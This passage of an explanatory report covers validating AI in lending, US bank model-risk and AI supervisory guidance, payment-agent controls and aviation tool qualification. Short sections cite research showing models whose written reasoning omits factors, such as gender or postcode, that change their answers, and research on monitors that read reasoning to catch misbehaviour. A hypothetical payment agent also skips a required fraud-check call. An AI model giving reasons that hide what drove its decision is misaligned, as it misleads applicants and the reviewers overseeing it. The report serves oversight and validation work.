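| Income raised to $5,500 | 148 of 200 (74%) | −6 points | 60% |
| Different postcode | 110 of 200 (55%) | −25 points | 0% |

Some of these differences could be chance. With refusal rates p₁ and p₂ and n runs of each version, the 95% margin of error for the difference is

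1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

The margin of error for the postcode is about 9 points, so the true effect is probably between 16 and 34 points. For income the margin is about 8 points, so the 6-point change could easily be chance. The lender would need roughly 770 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 6-point effect. It should also allow for the number of inputs it tests, because at this level of confidence one in 20 inputs with no effect will appear to have one.

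Debt is both a stated reason and a real one. The postcode had a large effect but never appeared in the reasoning, so a letter based on that reasoning would be incomplete and would hide possible discrimination. Income looks like an unsound reason, though the test hasn't proved this. The original result is a concern in itself, because the model would have approved the same application one time in five.

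*Walk the Talk?* (2025) found a similar pattern in a question about hiring a nurse. A model preferred candidate A, a man, in 26% of its answers. When the candidates' genders changed, it preferred A in 70% of them. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender. A single run of each version could have missed this shift. *Thought Branches* (2025) makes the same point about hints, which can change how often a model gives each answer even when its reasoning never mentions them.

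Running one application repeatedly shows what affected that applicant, which is the information required for the letter. To check whether the model treats a whole neighbourhood worse, the lender needs to test many applicants, as in the mortgage experiment. If the model runs at temperature zero, repetition adds little, and the lender can instead vary details that should not matter, such as the order of the documents.

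### Linked inputs and overlapping reasons

Changing one input at a time is difficult because the inputs are often linked. The applicant's debt payments take up 45% of income. Cutting them to $1,750 lowers that share to 35%, but raising income to $5,500 lowers it only to 41%. The small effect of income may therefore reflect the smaller change in this share. Raising income to about $6,430 would be a fairer comparison, because it also lowers the share to 35%. If the application states the share separately, the lender must update it too, or the model will receive contradictory figures. To choose comparable changes, the lender could borrow from the scorecard method and set each factor to its average among applicants who only just passed.

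A postcode can be correlated with other details in an application, such as the house price. If the lender changes the postcode but leaves the price alone, the application may combine details that hardly ever occur together, such as a very cheap house in an expensive district. The model's response to that application may reveal little about how it treats ordinary ones.

Changing only the postcode can also fail to reveal that a model disadvantages residents of one district. The model might ignore the postcode but mark people down for working for a particular local employer or using a particular bank branch, which those residents are more likely to do. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) separates the racial gap in loan refusals into the part that arises through financial factors such as debt and the part that remains after equalising those factors. In real mortgage data, it estimates the remaining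 part at 1.9 percentage points. This estimate could be wrong if the data lack some factor that affects both race and refusals, so the study also calculates how strong such a factor would have to be to explain the result away.

Even unrelated inputs can hide each other's effects. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose debts take up more than 43% of income, and anyone who missed a payment in the past year. An applicant with both problems would still be refused if only one were corrected, so a test that changes one input at a time would find no reason for the refusal. The lender also has to change inputs in pairs. Ten inputs make 45 pairs, so at 200 runs per pair this adds 9,000 runs.

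The same example shows why researchers can disagree about whether an explanation is faithful. Suppose the letter cites only the debts. One common test keeps only the cited factor and checks whether the decision stays the same. The loan is still refused, so the explanation gets the best possible score. Another test removes the cited factor and checks whether the decision changes. The loan is still refused, so the explanation gets the worst possible score. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between such tests should depend on what the explanation is for. For a refusal letter, the second test seems more useful, because a lender must not leave out a principal reason and this test shows that one is missing.

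*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family that applied for public housing in the US with assets above the limit and a home they already owned. Either was enough for refusal, but a language model explaining the decision cited only the assets. The explanation was true, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be refused. Arunkumar tested 20 models on refusals under seven sets of rules for housing, benefits and computer access. In 37% of the explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, no change to the cited facts could have reversed the decision. The strongest models avoided this problem in 92% to 99% of the cases with several reasons for refusal. Asking for every applicable rule helped the open models that had room to improve.

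### How far written reasoning can help

Written reasoning is still useful, partly because an input-change test covers only the factors the tester thinks of. If a model misreads a payslip and concludes that the applicant has lost her job, nobody may think to vary her employment status. A reviewer who reads the reasoning can spot the mistake and check the payslip. If the reasoning mentions the postcode, the lender also has good reason to investigate, even before it knows how much the postcode mattered.

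Reasoning that omits the postcode is weaker evidence than reasoning that mentions it. Suppose the postcode influences 1,000 of 10,000 refusals, and the written reasoning acknowledges this 70% of the time, roughly the average in Young's experiment. A reader would find 700 of these cases and miss 300, which would be among the 9,300 refusals whose reasoning never mentions the postcode. The chance that the postcode influenced any given one of those 9,300 would be about 3%, down from 10% for all refusals. At the 25% rate that Chen and colleagues measured for Claude, it would fall only to about 8%. Both rates come from tests that put hints in exam questions, which are a rough guide to postcodes in loan files, so a lender would have to measure its own rate.

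*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint experiments are too harsh, because reasoning can be faithful without naming a hint. The hint may change the steps, and the steps may then determine the answer. In one example, a model stretched the meaning of "electrical path" to reach the suggested answer. The written steps helped produce the answer, and a careful reader could have objected to them. This is a good defence of reading a model's reasoning to find mistakes, but a poor defence of copying that reasoning into a refusal letter. If a postcode leads a model to describe a house as weak collateral, the letter would cite the collateral and omit the postcode.

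AI safety research also supports using written reasoning alongside other checks. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that could read a model's reasoning detected misbehaviour better than monitors that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by researchers including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, recommends monitoring models' reasoning but warns that this misses some misbehaviour and may stop working as models change.

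A lender can avoid much of the problem by using the language model only to extract income and debts from the documents, while a scorecard or fixed rules make the decision and ordinary code selects the reasons. The reasons in the letter will then match the rules the lender applied. Arunkumar likewise recommends building explanations from the function that made the decision. The model can still copy the wrong income from a payslip, so someone needs to check the extracted figures against the documents.

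## US bank examiners: the 2026 guidance on models and AI

A lender that lets a scorecard make its decisions has to know whether the scorecard works. US banks treat this as a question of model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. Examiners from three federal agencies review how banks manage that risk: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In April 2026 the agencies issued new guidance on models, which does not cover generative AI, the kind that writes text. In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for AI.

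### How a bank validates a model

The April guidance appears in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2. It describes three components of validation. To illustrate them, suppose a bank has a statistical model that estimates the chance that a small business will default within a year.

Validators examine the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. If the developers fitted the model to loans from years of low interest rates, a validator should ask how it treats borrowers whose payments rise with rates. Testing the model on data from a later period may expose errors in how it treats them. When a model is too complex for anyone to assess its theory directly, the agencies accept other evidence, such as a comparison with a different model.

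Outcomes analysis compares the model's results with what happened. Say the model gave 1,000 businesses a 2% chance of default, so the bank expected 20 defaults, and 35 occurred. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be

√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 4.4,

and 35 would be more than three standard deviations too high. That would be very unlikely to happen by chance. But defaults are not independent, because one factory closure can ruin several of its suppliers, so the validator would check whether the extra defaults came from one town or industry before blaming the model.

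The bank also monitors the model while it is in use. A model that worked for dentists and shops may fail when the bank starts lending to restaurants, even though its code is the same. Depending on what it finds, the bank may adjust the results, recalibrate the model or rebuild it.

Throughout, the agencies look for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective and the standing in the bank to get the faults fixed. A junior analyst who finds the interest-rate problem but can't stop the launch does not provide effective challenge. The agencies also want banks to consider the risk from all their models together, including errors that models share because they rely on the same data or assumptions.

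This process is hard to apply to generative AI. A model that predicts loan defaults produces a number that the bank can compare with the next year's defaults. A language model that drafts a credit memo (the report a loan officer uses to make a decision) produces several pages of facts, calculations and judgments. A reviewer can check the facts against the borrower's documents immediately, but may have to wait years to learn whether the recommendation was sound. By then, the supplier will probably have replaced the model.

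### What changed in April 2026

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, which had guided model validation since April 2011. The agencies now put more weight on materiality, which depends on a model's purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally count as riskier. If a bank decides a model is immaterial, it may only need to keep track of it and watch for changes that would make it material. SR 26-2 sets no interval for reviewing models, whereas SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year.

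Scaling the effort this way lets validators spend their time on the models that could do the most harm. But if the bank wrongly labels a model immaterial, that model gets little of the scrutiny that would reveal the mistake.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that use many complex models or do business beyond ordinary community banking.

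The agencies set no enforceable standard and state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that examiners can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to an "unsafe or unsound" practice, the general ground on which US bank supervisors intervene. An examiner who finds an untested default model can therefore object if the lack of testing endangers the bank, but not merely because the bank ignored SR 26-2.

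Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The guidance therefore covers a modest model of loan defaults, but not an AI agent that can move money or a program that moves money according to fixed rules.

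The guidance will cover only part of many systems. If a language model extracts an applicant's income and a scorecard makes the decision, only the scorecard is in scope, although the agencies list input quality among the sources of a model's risk.

The OCC issued the same guidance to national banks in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026). According to the AI vendor Roval AI, the OCC also promised in the bulletin that a public request for information about AI would follow "in the near future". It is unclear whether the agencies have published the request.

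### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, to help examiners assess how banks use AI in areas such as lending, payments and fraud detection. The OCC defines "Super Intelligence" as the technologies that federal law had called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term does not refer to machines more capable than people. It comes from an executive order and took effect as federal terminology that autumn. The OCC used AI to help prepare the document, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

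The framework has sixteen components under six headings, which the OCC calls pillars. Some components belong to more than one pillar.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is unfit for purpose | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human control, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
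| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | Governance, human control, performance monitoring, reporting |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing, documentation and auditability, supplier risk, internal audit and independent challenge |

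*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that before a bank starts using a system, it may record what the system is for, what it is not for, who can call on it, which data it can reach and what actions it can take. The record may also state when a person must review the system's work or suspend the system. This gives an examiner a specification to check the system against. Without it, nobody can tell whether an agent that emailed a customer was doing its job or exceeding its permissions.

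The OCC distinguishes two forms of human control. With a "human in the loop", a person approves each output or action before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and has the authority and the practical ability to intervene. Someone who only receives a report the next morning lacks that practical ability, because they cannot stop a payment made the night before.

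The range, rigour and frequency of testing should depend on materiality, as should the independence of the testers. Monitoring may cover rare events that could do serious harm, as well as average performance. For the more consequential systems, a bank may also rehearse how staff would notice a failure, suspend the system and carry on the work without it.

The OCC told banks that its framework for examiners sets no supervisory expectations and that they need not use it to assess their own AI, as Newsroom America reports in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks also don't have to treat AI as a separate category of risk or decide separately how much AI risk to accept. Morrison Foerster's summary accordingly uses "may" and "could" throughout. A bank that knows which questions examiners may ask will probably prepare answers, but the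 framework gives examiners no power to require the records it mentions.

### A credit memo and a payment agent

The OCC suggests that banks could classify a system by the consequences of failure, the transfer of agency (how far the bank lets the system act for it) and the degree of human oversight, with less weight on technical sophistication. For example, it says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers.

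Applied to two systems that a bank might run on the same language model, these criteria give very different results.

| | Model that drafts credit memos | Agent that releases payments |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of failure | A bad loan or an unjustified refusal | Money in the wrong account |
| Can the bank undo it? | Usually, until it signs the loan | Often not, once an instant payment has settled |
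| Transfer of agency | Low: the model writes and a person decides | High: the agent acts |
| Human oversight | A loan officer reviews each memo | Staff monitor the flow and can halt it |

The payment agent belongs in a higher tier. The OCC suggests such a system may warrant tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight, more independent validation and better arrangements for recovery.

The memo model belongs in the lower tier only if loan officers' reviews catch its errors. Suppose 5% of memos contain a serious error. To test the reviews, the bank plants 20 similar errors in memos, and officers catch 12 of them, or 60%. At that rate, officers would miss 40% of the serious errors, so about 2% of all memos would still contain a serious error when the loan decision is made. If officers trust the drafts so much that they catch almost nothing, the model is in effect making the decisions,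 whatever the bank's records show. Automation bias can therefore move a system into a higher tier even when its software hasn't changed.

The bank can also move the payment agent down a tier by changing its permissions. Because no person could usefully approve 2,000 payments an hour, the agent could release small payments to established payees by itself and send the rest, such as any payment to a new account, to a person for approval. The Morrison Foerster summary lists how broad a system's permissions are and how reversible its actions are among the factors that a bank may consider, and this arrangement changes both without changing the language model's reliability.

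A classification can also go out of date. If the bank later connects the memo model to software that approves small loans automatically, the model's text becomes an input to a decision that no officer sees. That would plainly be a material change, and the summary mentions fresh assessments after such changes.

### Validating the whole system

Neither text tells a bank how to test a language model. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues address this more fully in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (July 2026), arguing that a financial firm should not approve a system on the basis of its language model's good benchmark score. They work for Prometeia, an Italian firm that validates AI systems for financial institutions, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but their reasons are good.

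Benchmarks test a model alone, but a bank uses it within a system that may also search documents, insert what it finds into a prompt, call other software and pass difficult cases to staff. If the search returns last year's lending policy, an excellent model will reason correctly but use the wrong limits. Even a demanding test of calculation such as *RiskReason* can't detect this error, because it puts all the facts in the question. Payzun and colleagues call benchmarks "sampling instruments", useful for choosing between models but not for showing that a particular bank's system is ready.

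They divide validation into five pillars, which a bank assesses separately:

- Data: whether the test cases and the documents the system searches are accurate, complete and suited to the use.
- Model design: whether the choice of model, search method and prompts fits the task. A small model may be enough for sorting forms.
- Performance: whether answers are correct, based on the evidence and stable under rewording, and whether the system refers uncertain cases to a person.
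- Use and governance: who is responsible, how the bank controls changes, and what triggers a new validation.
- IT architecture and implementation: whether the system stays fast, secure and available under load, and what happens when a supplier's service fails.

The result should be a package of evidence that supports approval, conditional approval or rejection. A single average is not enough, because good performance on common cases can hide a rare but serious failure. For the payment agent, a 99.9% success rate is worse if the failures are payments to fraudsters than if they are late payments.

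Agents also need tests of their process, because an unsafe process can produce a correct result. For example, a supplier's invoice for $48,000 might show new bank details, a common sign of fraud. The bank's procedure is to phone the supplier. The agent skips the call, fails to read the new details because of a software error, and pays the old account, which happens to be the right one.

This would pass a black-box test, which examines only the request and the result. A grey-box test adds partial information, such as a summary of the tools the agent used, and might show that the agent made no call. A white-box test covers every step, including failed attempts and the exact values the agent passed to other software, and would show both faults. Payzun and colleagues argue that the more power an agent has over real systems, the more the bank needs to inspect its steps. These steps are recorded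 actions, so inspecting them does not rely on the model's written reasoning to be faithful.

When a test fails, replaying it can locate the cause. The tester runs the same case again with the correct documents supplied, a simulated reply from the payment software, or another model. If the agent succeeds once it has the right documents, the bank should repair the search and leave the model alone, because buying a better model would cost money without fixing the fault.

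All this depends on an audit trail, meaning records from which an outsider can reconstruct how an output was produced, checked and approved. Payzun and colleagues want logs to identify the prompts, the documents retrieved, the model and data versions, the tools called and any errors. Logs that contain customers' details create a privacy risk, so a bank may need to store references to documents instead of copies.

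Banks often use one language model to mark another's answers, since expert reviewers are slow and costly. The paper lists 19 pitfalls of doing this. Marking models tend to give higher scores to long answers, confident references and text from their own family of models, and several may reach the same wrong answer. The remedies include using several different marking models, keeping their versions fixed, and using examples that people have already scored. When the models' scores differ widely, an expert should review the case, because an average would hide the disagreement.

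When a bank changes the model, prompt or search index, it should test the system again on cases the system has handled well, on its known failures and on high-risk situations. Before a full launch, the bank can run the new version in "shadow mode", where it processes real cases but its answers have no effect, and then give it a small share of live work.

Payzun and colleagues present no experimental evidence that banks that follow this programme have fewer failures. They also set no thresholds, so a bank could document all five pillars and still not know whether 50 test cases were enough.

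### Treating answers as a distribution

Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), who work in risk modelling at the bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa, address that last question in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*. They propose that validators study the whole distribution of a language model's answers. As with the refused loan application, the tester runs the same task many times, then changes something, such as the wording or the customer's nationality, and runs it again. The tester groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how much each group's share of the answers changes.

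In their example, a borrower earns €60,000 a year, pays €24,000 towards debts and has missed no payments. Debt payments take up 40% of income, which is medium risk under the rules in the prompt (30% to 50%). The team asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to classify the borrower with five wordings, 100 times each at three temperature settings.

The correct answer was the same throughout, but the share of wrong "high risk" answers depended strongly on the wording. Asking the model to review the ratio did not reliably reduce the errors and sometimes increased them. With one wording, the model sometimes began its reply with "High risk", worked through the numbers and ended with "Medium risk". These replies were wrong if only the first classification counted, but that wording was 100% correct if the whole reply counted. The bank has to score the answers the way it will use them, because a loan officer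 would read to the end, but software that takes the first line would record the borrower as high-risk.

To compare two distributions, Garcia-Lorite and Merino use measures such as the total variation distance. If an answer has share pᵢ before a change and qᵢ after it, the distance is

D = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …).

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. They also multiply each outcome's share by its cost and add up the results, which gives the expected loss. The difference between the two measures matters for controls. Suppose the bank adds a check that makes the payment agent hold more suspicious payments. With invented figures:

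| Outcome | Cost | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct payment | $0 | 97.0% | 95.9% |
| Valid payment held by mistake | $20 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Payment to the wrong account | $50,000 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Expected loss per payment | | $250.50 | $50.80 |

The distance between the two columns is only ½ × (1.1 + 1.5 + 0.4) = 1.5 percentage points, or 0.015. The check raises total errors from 3.0% to 4.1% but cuts the expected loss by about 80%, because it replaces expensive errors with cheap ones. A validator who looked only at accuracy would reject a very good control, and one who used only the distance would think it had almost no effect.

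The most expensive outcome is also the rarest, so a small sample may miss it. Garcia-Lorite and Merino saw the same problem when they asked the model for the best music album ever. After they told it that the user disliked its usual choice, 50 runs produced seven different albums and 300 runs produced eleven. By the 3/n rule, supporting a claim that wrong-account payments occur less than 0.1% of the time would take about 3,000 varied test payments with no such error.

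The album test also showed that an instruction can be a fragile control. When the user's dislike of *The Dark Side of the Moon* came in one message and the question in the next, the model still named that album in 4% of runs at the two higher temperatures. When both were in a single prompt, it never named the album in 300 runs. A validator would therefore treat moving an instruction from one message to another as a change that calls for new tests, even though a software developer might regard it as tidying up.

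The error rates come from one inexpensive model and one borrower, so they are weak evidence about other systems. But the method uses only the model's answers, so a bank can apply it to a commercial model whose workings the supplier keeps secret. It also gives validators a partial substitute for outcomes analysis when the right answer follows from written rules. Written rules don't determine a credit memo's overall recommendation, so in that case the distribution of answers can show only whether the model is consistent.

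### Do the federal texts leave a gap?

State banking agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the agencies' umbrella group had published a guide with questions for examiners to ask about AI, documents to request and risk tiers. The guide is likely to reach many small banks that the OCC does not supervise and that fall well below the $30 billion mark in SR 26-2.

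Critics of the federal approach think that excluding generative AI leaves too much open. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, asks whether a bank could name the person, rather than a committee or department, accountable for each AI agent in its critical work "without making a phone call first". It argues that closing the gap requires every existing part of a bank's governance, from procurement to internal audit, to adapt to machines that act without being asked.

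Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, takes a more relaxed view. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, he argues that examiners already have usable tools, although the federal guidance stopped short of rules. The agencies' texts partly support him. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and its partners expect a bank's general risk management to determine the controls for any system the guidance does not cover. Morrison Foerster, summarizing the OCC framework, also notes that using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations.

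The reply works well for duties that depend on results. An inaccurate refusal letter, for example, breaks Regulation B whether a clerk, a scorecard or an agent wrote it. The reply works less well for precautions taken before anything goes wrong. Suppose an examiner finds a payment agent that has made no serious mistakes but has no named owner, no repeated tests and no record of its permissions. The examiner can't cite SR 26-2, which excludes agents, or the OCC framework, which sets no expectations. The examiner would have to argue that running the agent this way is unsafe or unsound, which is harder to prove before a loss than after one.

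The OCC framework at least makes examiners more likely to ask national banks who owns the agent. It lists accountable executives and owners for each use, but only as something a bank may have. The critics are therefore right about enforcement, though examiners can start asking questions without new rules, as Harker says.

The agencies have reason to be cautious. A detailed testing standard from 2024 would have been of little use for agents that work alone for hours, and a bank that had to follow it would have spent money on the wrong tests. Agencies can avoid this problem by regulating what a system can do to the outside world, which changes much more slowly than the technology inside it. US securities regulators have taken this approach to trading software for more than a decade.

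### Limits that don't depend on the program

On 1 August 2012 the stockbroking firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a failure that did not involve AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in an October 2013 order.

Knight was updating the software that sent its orders to stock exchanges. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In late July 2012 a technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work.

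When trading opened, the eighth server interpreted the flag the old way and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders without tracking whether it had already bought or sold enough shares. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then removed the new code from the seven good servers, which made those run Power Peg too.

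Under the definitions in SR 26-2, software like this would not count as a model, because it followed fixed rules with no statistical or financial theory behind them. But it would rank high on the OCC's criteria, because it acted by itself and very quickly, and its trades were hard to undo. Testing the new code more thoroughly would not have prevented the loss, because the new code worked and the fault was in a server that didn't have it.

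A limit between the software and the market could have contained the damage even if no one understood the cause. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that would block further orders. The firm ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold. If these positions had built up evenly, they would have passed $2 million in about one second.

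The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, already required such controls. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size looks wrong, or if it appears to be a duplicate. The broker must review these checks regularly and, with narrow exceptions, control them directly, so it can't rely on a customer's assurance that the customer's own software is safe.

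Each year the broker's chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. In its 2012 certificate, Knight instead stated that it had processes in place to comply. The SEC treated both this and the missing controls as violations, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. British regulators go further than this one-person certification by making managers across a financial firm personally responsible.

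The Market Access Rule covers brokers' orders, not bank payments, but a bank could limit its payment agent in the same way. If the agent normally releases up to $1 million an hour, separate software that the agent has no permission to change could block anything above $1.5 million in any hour. A misread document, a malicious instruction or a server that missed an update might make the agent pay every invoice a hundred times, but the bank would lose at most $1.5 million in the first hour. The bank can check the limit with ordinary software tests, and the limit still applies when the supplier replaces the language model.

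The cap would not stop a single $48,000 payment to a fraudster, which looks like normal business. To catch that, the bank needs a rule about new accounts or a person who phones the supplier. The cap may also hold up valid payments on the busiest day of the year, and staff will be tempted to raise it. Whoever sets the cap is therefore deciding how much the bank is prepared to lose before someone intervenes, and an examiner can ask who made that decision without knowing how the agent works.

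## Aviation: when a tool's output may be relied on unchecked

Aircraft manufacturers use software tools to write and test the programs that fly their aircraft, so a faulty tool can leave errors in those programs. Tool qualification is aviation's process for showing that a team can trust a tool when nobody fully checks its output. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, applied this idea to AI in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026. EASA (2026) argued that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but that people who rely on the output in safety-related work without that check should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

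The conference paper has no legal force, but the principle is much older than the AI it now covers.

### What a tool can get wrong

DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, is the standard that aviation authorities normally accept for software on board aircraft. It sorts software into levels by the worst effect a failure could have. A Level A failure could cause a crash, while a Level D failure might give the crew slightly more work. Developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D.

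A companion standard, DO-330, covers tools. A tool needs qualification if nobody verifies its output and it replaces, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires. A tool that generates code can insert an error into the flight software, while a tool that checks code can only fail to detect one. A missed error does more harm if the team also uses the tool's result to skip other work. For example, a team might drop some tests because an analysis program reported that the code never divides by zero.

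The standards combine these possibilities with the software level to give a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Tool could insert an error | Tool could miss an error, and the team skips other work because of it | Tool could miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | Hazardous | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
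| C | Major | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | Minor | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-5, the team states what the tool must do on its project, tests it in the setting where the team will use it, and keeps track of the exact version. The team doesn't need to know how the tool works internally. TQL-4 adds more detailed requirements for the tool and testing against them. From TQL-3 up to TQL-1, the tool's developer must also show which requirement each part of the code serves and measure how thoroughly the tests exercise that code. The evidence for TQL-1 is close to that required for Level A flight software.

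### A model that writes flight software

Suppose a language model writes the code for a Level A program that controls an aircraft's wing flaps, which can break if they extend at high speed. The program may extend the flaps only if the pilot has moved the lever and either the speed is below 200 knots or the aircraft is in maintenance mode on the ground.

Engineers then compare the code with the requirement and run tests based on the requirement. At Level A, the tests must also achieve "modified condition/decision coverage", which means showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. With three conditions there are eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

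| Lever moved | Below 200 knots | Maintenance mode | Flaps extend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in the lever, so the lever matters. The first and third rows show the same for speed, and the last two rows show it for maintenance mode.

Now suppose the model has added an unrequested branch that extends the flaps whenever the speed sensor sends no reading. Tests based on the requirement would never trigger the branch, so the coverage measurement would show that this code had not run. The engineers would look for a requirement behind it, find none and delete it. They can check the model's code as they would a junior engineer's, without knowing anything about the model, so the model needs no qualification.

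Having a model write code that the team still verifies saves less work than it seems to, because verification often takes longer than writing. After a year of clean code, a manager may want to drop the reviews. If that happened, the team would be relying on the model not to insert errors and would have to qualify it to TQL-1.

Some conventional code generators, such as SCADE KCG, can meet TQL-1. They translate precisely defined diagrams into code by fixed rules, so their developers can specify the correct output for any diagram. Developers of a language model can't do this for requests in English, which have no single correct translation into code. Measuring coverage is also of little use, because a language model performs nearly the same multiplications and additions for every request. A few tests would run almost all of its program code, but engineers would learn very little from them about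 how its billions of learned numbers will shape its response to the next request.

### A model that reviews test results

The flap program now goes through 10,000 test runs. DO-178C requires the team to confirm that the results are correct and to explain any discrepancy. The company gives this job to a language model and files the model's verdicts without reading the logs again.

This model only reads test logs and never changes the flight software. But if the flaps extend at 204 knots in one run and the model dismisses the reading as sensor noise, the fault stays in the program. Because the model replaces a required step and nobody checks its work, the company has to qualify it to TQL-5, or to TQL-4 if it also uses the model's verdicts to justify skipping another review. The model that writes the flight software does not need qualification here, although its task sounds more dangerous.

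To support the case for qualification, the company might plant 300 discrepancies in old logs. Even if the model finds them all, the 3/n rule allows a miss rate of up to about 1%. If the real logs contain 20 discrepancies, the chance of missing at least one could be as high as

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%.

DO-330 sets no acceptable miss rate, because tool qualification was developed for conventional programs, which give the same output for the same input. DO-178B, an older version of the flight-software standard, allowed teams to qualify only tools of that kind. A language model may pass a test once and fail it the next time. In *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026), who works for Wind River, which sells operating systems to aircraft manufacturers, argues that such probabilistic results don't really fit the qualification process. He also asks whether anyone can estimate how many errors an AI tool will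 miss or explain how it reached a verdict.

Engineers miss things too, especially after several thousand logs, and nobody measures their miss rate. A company could compare them with the model by giving them the same planted discrepancies. If the model does better, that is a good reason to use it alongside the engineers, but not yet to replace them, since they may catch different faults.

It would take less work to have the model write a short, ordinary program that flags every run in which the flaps extend at 200 knots or more outside maintenance mode. Engineers can test that program thoroughly and qualify it to TQL-5, and it will always give the same result for the same log. They would still have to read the logs for problems the program does not check for.

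### When one model checks another

DO-178C requires independence for many of the Level A checks, so either a tool or someone other than the developer has to do them. A company could therefore have one model write the flap code, have another from the same family review the results, and call the review independent.

The requirement gives the limit as "200 knots" without specifying the type of speed. The engineers meant airspeed, the speed of the aircraft through the air, which determines the force on the flaps. Suppose both models interpret it as speed over the ground. In a 50-knot headwind, an aircraft moving at 190 knots over the ground has an airspeed of 240 knots. The code extends the flaps, which matches the reviewing model's expected result, so the run passes. The four tests in the table would also pass if the reviewing model had written them.

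Results from Gorbett, Kim and their colleagues suggest that using a reviewing model from another supplier would only slightly reduce the risk of such a common-cause error. In this example, a better check would be a review by an engineer who knows why the limit exists, or a simulation of the forces on the flaps.

Human programmers aren't fully independent of each other either. In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 students or student teams write the same program separately, then ran a million tests on each version. Several versions failed on the same test far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

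### Three billion hours

For large aircraft, European and US authorities want a catastrophic failure to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5%, as in the 3/n rule, gives

T = ln 20/λ ≈ 3/10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours.

One unit running continuously would need about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years without a failure, and any change to the software would restart the count.

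Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing can't establish rates this low. They also considered running several separately written versions of a program and taking the majority result. The calculated failure rate is tiny only if the versions fail independently, and showing that they do would take just as many hours of testing.

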